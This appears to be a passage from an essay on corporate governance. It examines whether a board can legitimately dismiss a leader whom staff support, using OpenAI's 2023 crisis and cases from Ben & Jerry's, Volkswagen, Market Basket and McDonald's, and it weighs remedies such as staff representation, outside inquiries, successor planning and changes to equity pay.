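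Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, are much more critical. They argue that directors who can override investors and answer to nobody may harm the investors and defeat their own mission. Their other example is Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream company, whose independent directors could overrule its owner, Unilever, on its social mission. In July 2021 the directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Unilever lost billions of dollars in market value during the dispute that followed. In 2022 it gave the licensee everything he needed to sell the ice cream permanently, the opposite of what the directors wanted. Similarly, Fried and Reiter say OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman partly over safety, but he returned and some of the most safety-minded researchers later left.

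The comparison is good evidence that an independent board can fail badly, but it helps much less in deciding whether OpenAI's staff were right. The directors' plan backfired largely because staff, executives and Microsoft defeated it, so it would be circular to use that defeat to prove that the directors deserved to lose. Fried and Reiter also acknowledge that they don't know whether society is better off with such directors at OpenAI.

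Employees who think a board has betrayed the charity's purpose can appeal to the attorney general. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees joined the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell in an open letter against the plan to end the nonprofit's control, Fortune reported. An appeal leaves the decision to an official who represents the public, but it is slow, and an attorney general would be unlikely to settle a dispute like the one over Altman in a weekend.

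The attorneys general of California and Delaware strengthened the board's legal position that October. Under the terms they accepted, OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding questions of safety and security, and a committee of the nonprofit can halt the release of a model. Shareholders other than the nonprofit can remove up to a third of the directors in any 12 months, but only with two-thirds of their votes. Microsoft owns 27% of the company and these shareholders together own 74%, so if votes match holdings, Microsoft has more than a third of their votes and can block any such removal. These rules limit what investors can do to the directors, but they would not stop employees from threatening to leave again.

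### Must a board be able to keep its staff?

Some critics think a board that loses its staff has failed at its job, whatever its reasons for acting. Constangy wrote that OpenAI's directors seemed either ignorant of or indifferent to the employees' rapport with Altman. Charan called the crisis a failure "of governance, of imagination, of humility". INSEAD Knowledge disagreed that the crisis was simply the board's fault, though it noted that the board had limited experience, had lost three members without replacing them, and lacked people who understood Microsoft.

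The criticism is fair if it concerns preparation. Directors who have reason to expect that most of the staff will leave should plan for it or act differently. But if a dismissal is judged wrong because most of the staff would leave over it, any chief executive with enough loyal staff has a veto. Suppose two chief executives mislead their boards in the same way, but 30% of staff would follow the first out and 95% would follow the second. Under this test, only the first board may dismiss its chief executive. The second chief executive would also become safer with each loyalist he hired and each possible successor he drove away.

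A better test is whether the directors took reasonable steps to keep the staff, such as preparing a successor and explaining as much as they lawfully could. If they did, a mass departure would be poor evidence of incompetence. OpenAI's directors would still do badly on this test.

Scholars disagree about what kind of director would do better. Tallarita wants AI companies to choose directors with different viewpoints and more "cognitive distance" than is usual. The Harvard chapter suggests that OpenAI's board may have misjudged the staff because it was too distant from their daily work. But Ilya Sutskever worked alongside the staff and misjudged them too, so adding insiders might not have helped much.

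### Remedies and their costs

Directors who can't publish their reasons could show the evidence to a few elected representatives of the staff who had promised confidentiality. These employees could tell their colleagues whether the accusations seemed serious. But the representatives might leak the evidence or warn the leader, and they might have as much equity at stake as everyone else.

Germany goes further by letting staff at companies with more than 2,000 employees elect half of the supervisory board. This board appoints and dismisses the top managers, though the shareholders' side can win a tied vote. McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggest that employees, safety organisations or the government could choose some of the directors at AI companies. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes worker-run committees at OpenAI and Anthropic with more say over management's decisions.

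Staff who have representation can still protect a leader. In April 2015, employee representatives at Volkswagen backed the chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, against the chairman, Ferdinand Piëch, who then resigned. That September, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had cheated on diesel emissions tests, and Winterkorn resigned.

An outside inquiry before dismissal gives the leader a hearing and gives staff a reason to wait. Market Basket's directors commissioned one before they dismissed Arthur T. Demoulas in 2025, but they weakened it by hiring investigators from a firm that also represented them. A hurried inquiry can miss a lot. McDonald's dismissed its chief executive, Steve Easterbrook, in 2019 after lawyers investigated his relationship with an employee, and let him keep a large severance package. The following year, a tip led the company to evidence of relationships with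 three more employees, and he eventually repaid more than $105 million.

Staff could also promise not to resign or strike for, say, 30 days while an inquiry begins. The staff who campaigned at OpenAI in 2023 and Market Basket in 2014 made no such promise. A waiting period gives rivals time to recruit the company's staff, and it helps the leader if his allies spend it campaigning, as two of Demoulas's lieutenants did in 2025.

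Several boards have named an interim leader, with mixed results. Experienced insiders kept Market Basket running in 2025, but Mira Murati had less than a day to prepare at OpenAI, and Automattic's finance chief lost his job within days of replacing the founder. Preparing a successor secretly is risky because that person may warn the founder. A board can avoid this by routinely choosing an emergency successor every year, so that the choice doesn't reveal a plan to remove the founder. The founder would probably still influence the choice.

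Nobody in these disputes seems to have tried a secret ballot on reinstating a leader. Wikimedia's anonymous staff survey in 2015 came closest, and it gave the directors clear evidence, but they were slow to use it. Anonymous petitions also have some legal protection in the United States. In one case described in the NLRB's *Protected Concerted Activity*, a dental association fired a supervisor for refusing to name employees who had anonymously signed a petition against top management, and the labour board found the dismissal unlawful. But employees may expect a ballot to bind the directors, even if the board calls it advisory.

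Staff would face less financial pressure if their payouts depended less on the founder. Suppose an employee owns $2 million in shares that would lose 80% of their value if the founder left. Dismissing him would cost her $1.6 million, but only $800,000 if she had already sold half her shares. The Harvard chapter notes that OpenAI has moved towards more frequent share sales, though it did so to satisfy current and former employees.

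The same chapter considers giving employees more shares if the company meets safety targets over three years. An outside referee would have to judge the results, since a board that had abandoned the mission could set easy targets. Some dangers might also not appear until long after the three years ended. Paying employees in cash instead would break the link with the founder more completely, but few start-ups can afford it. It would also leave some employees rich enough to resign at will, including in support of a founder.
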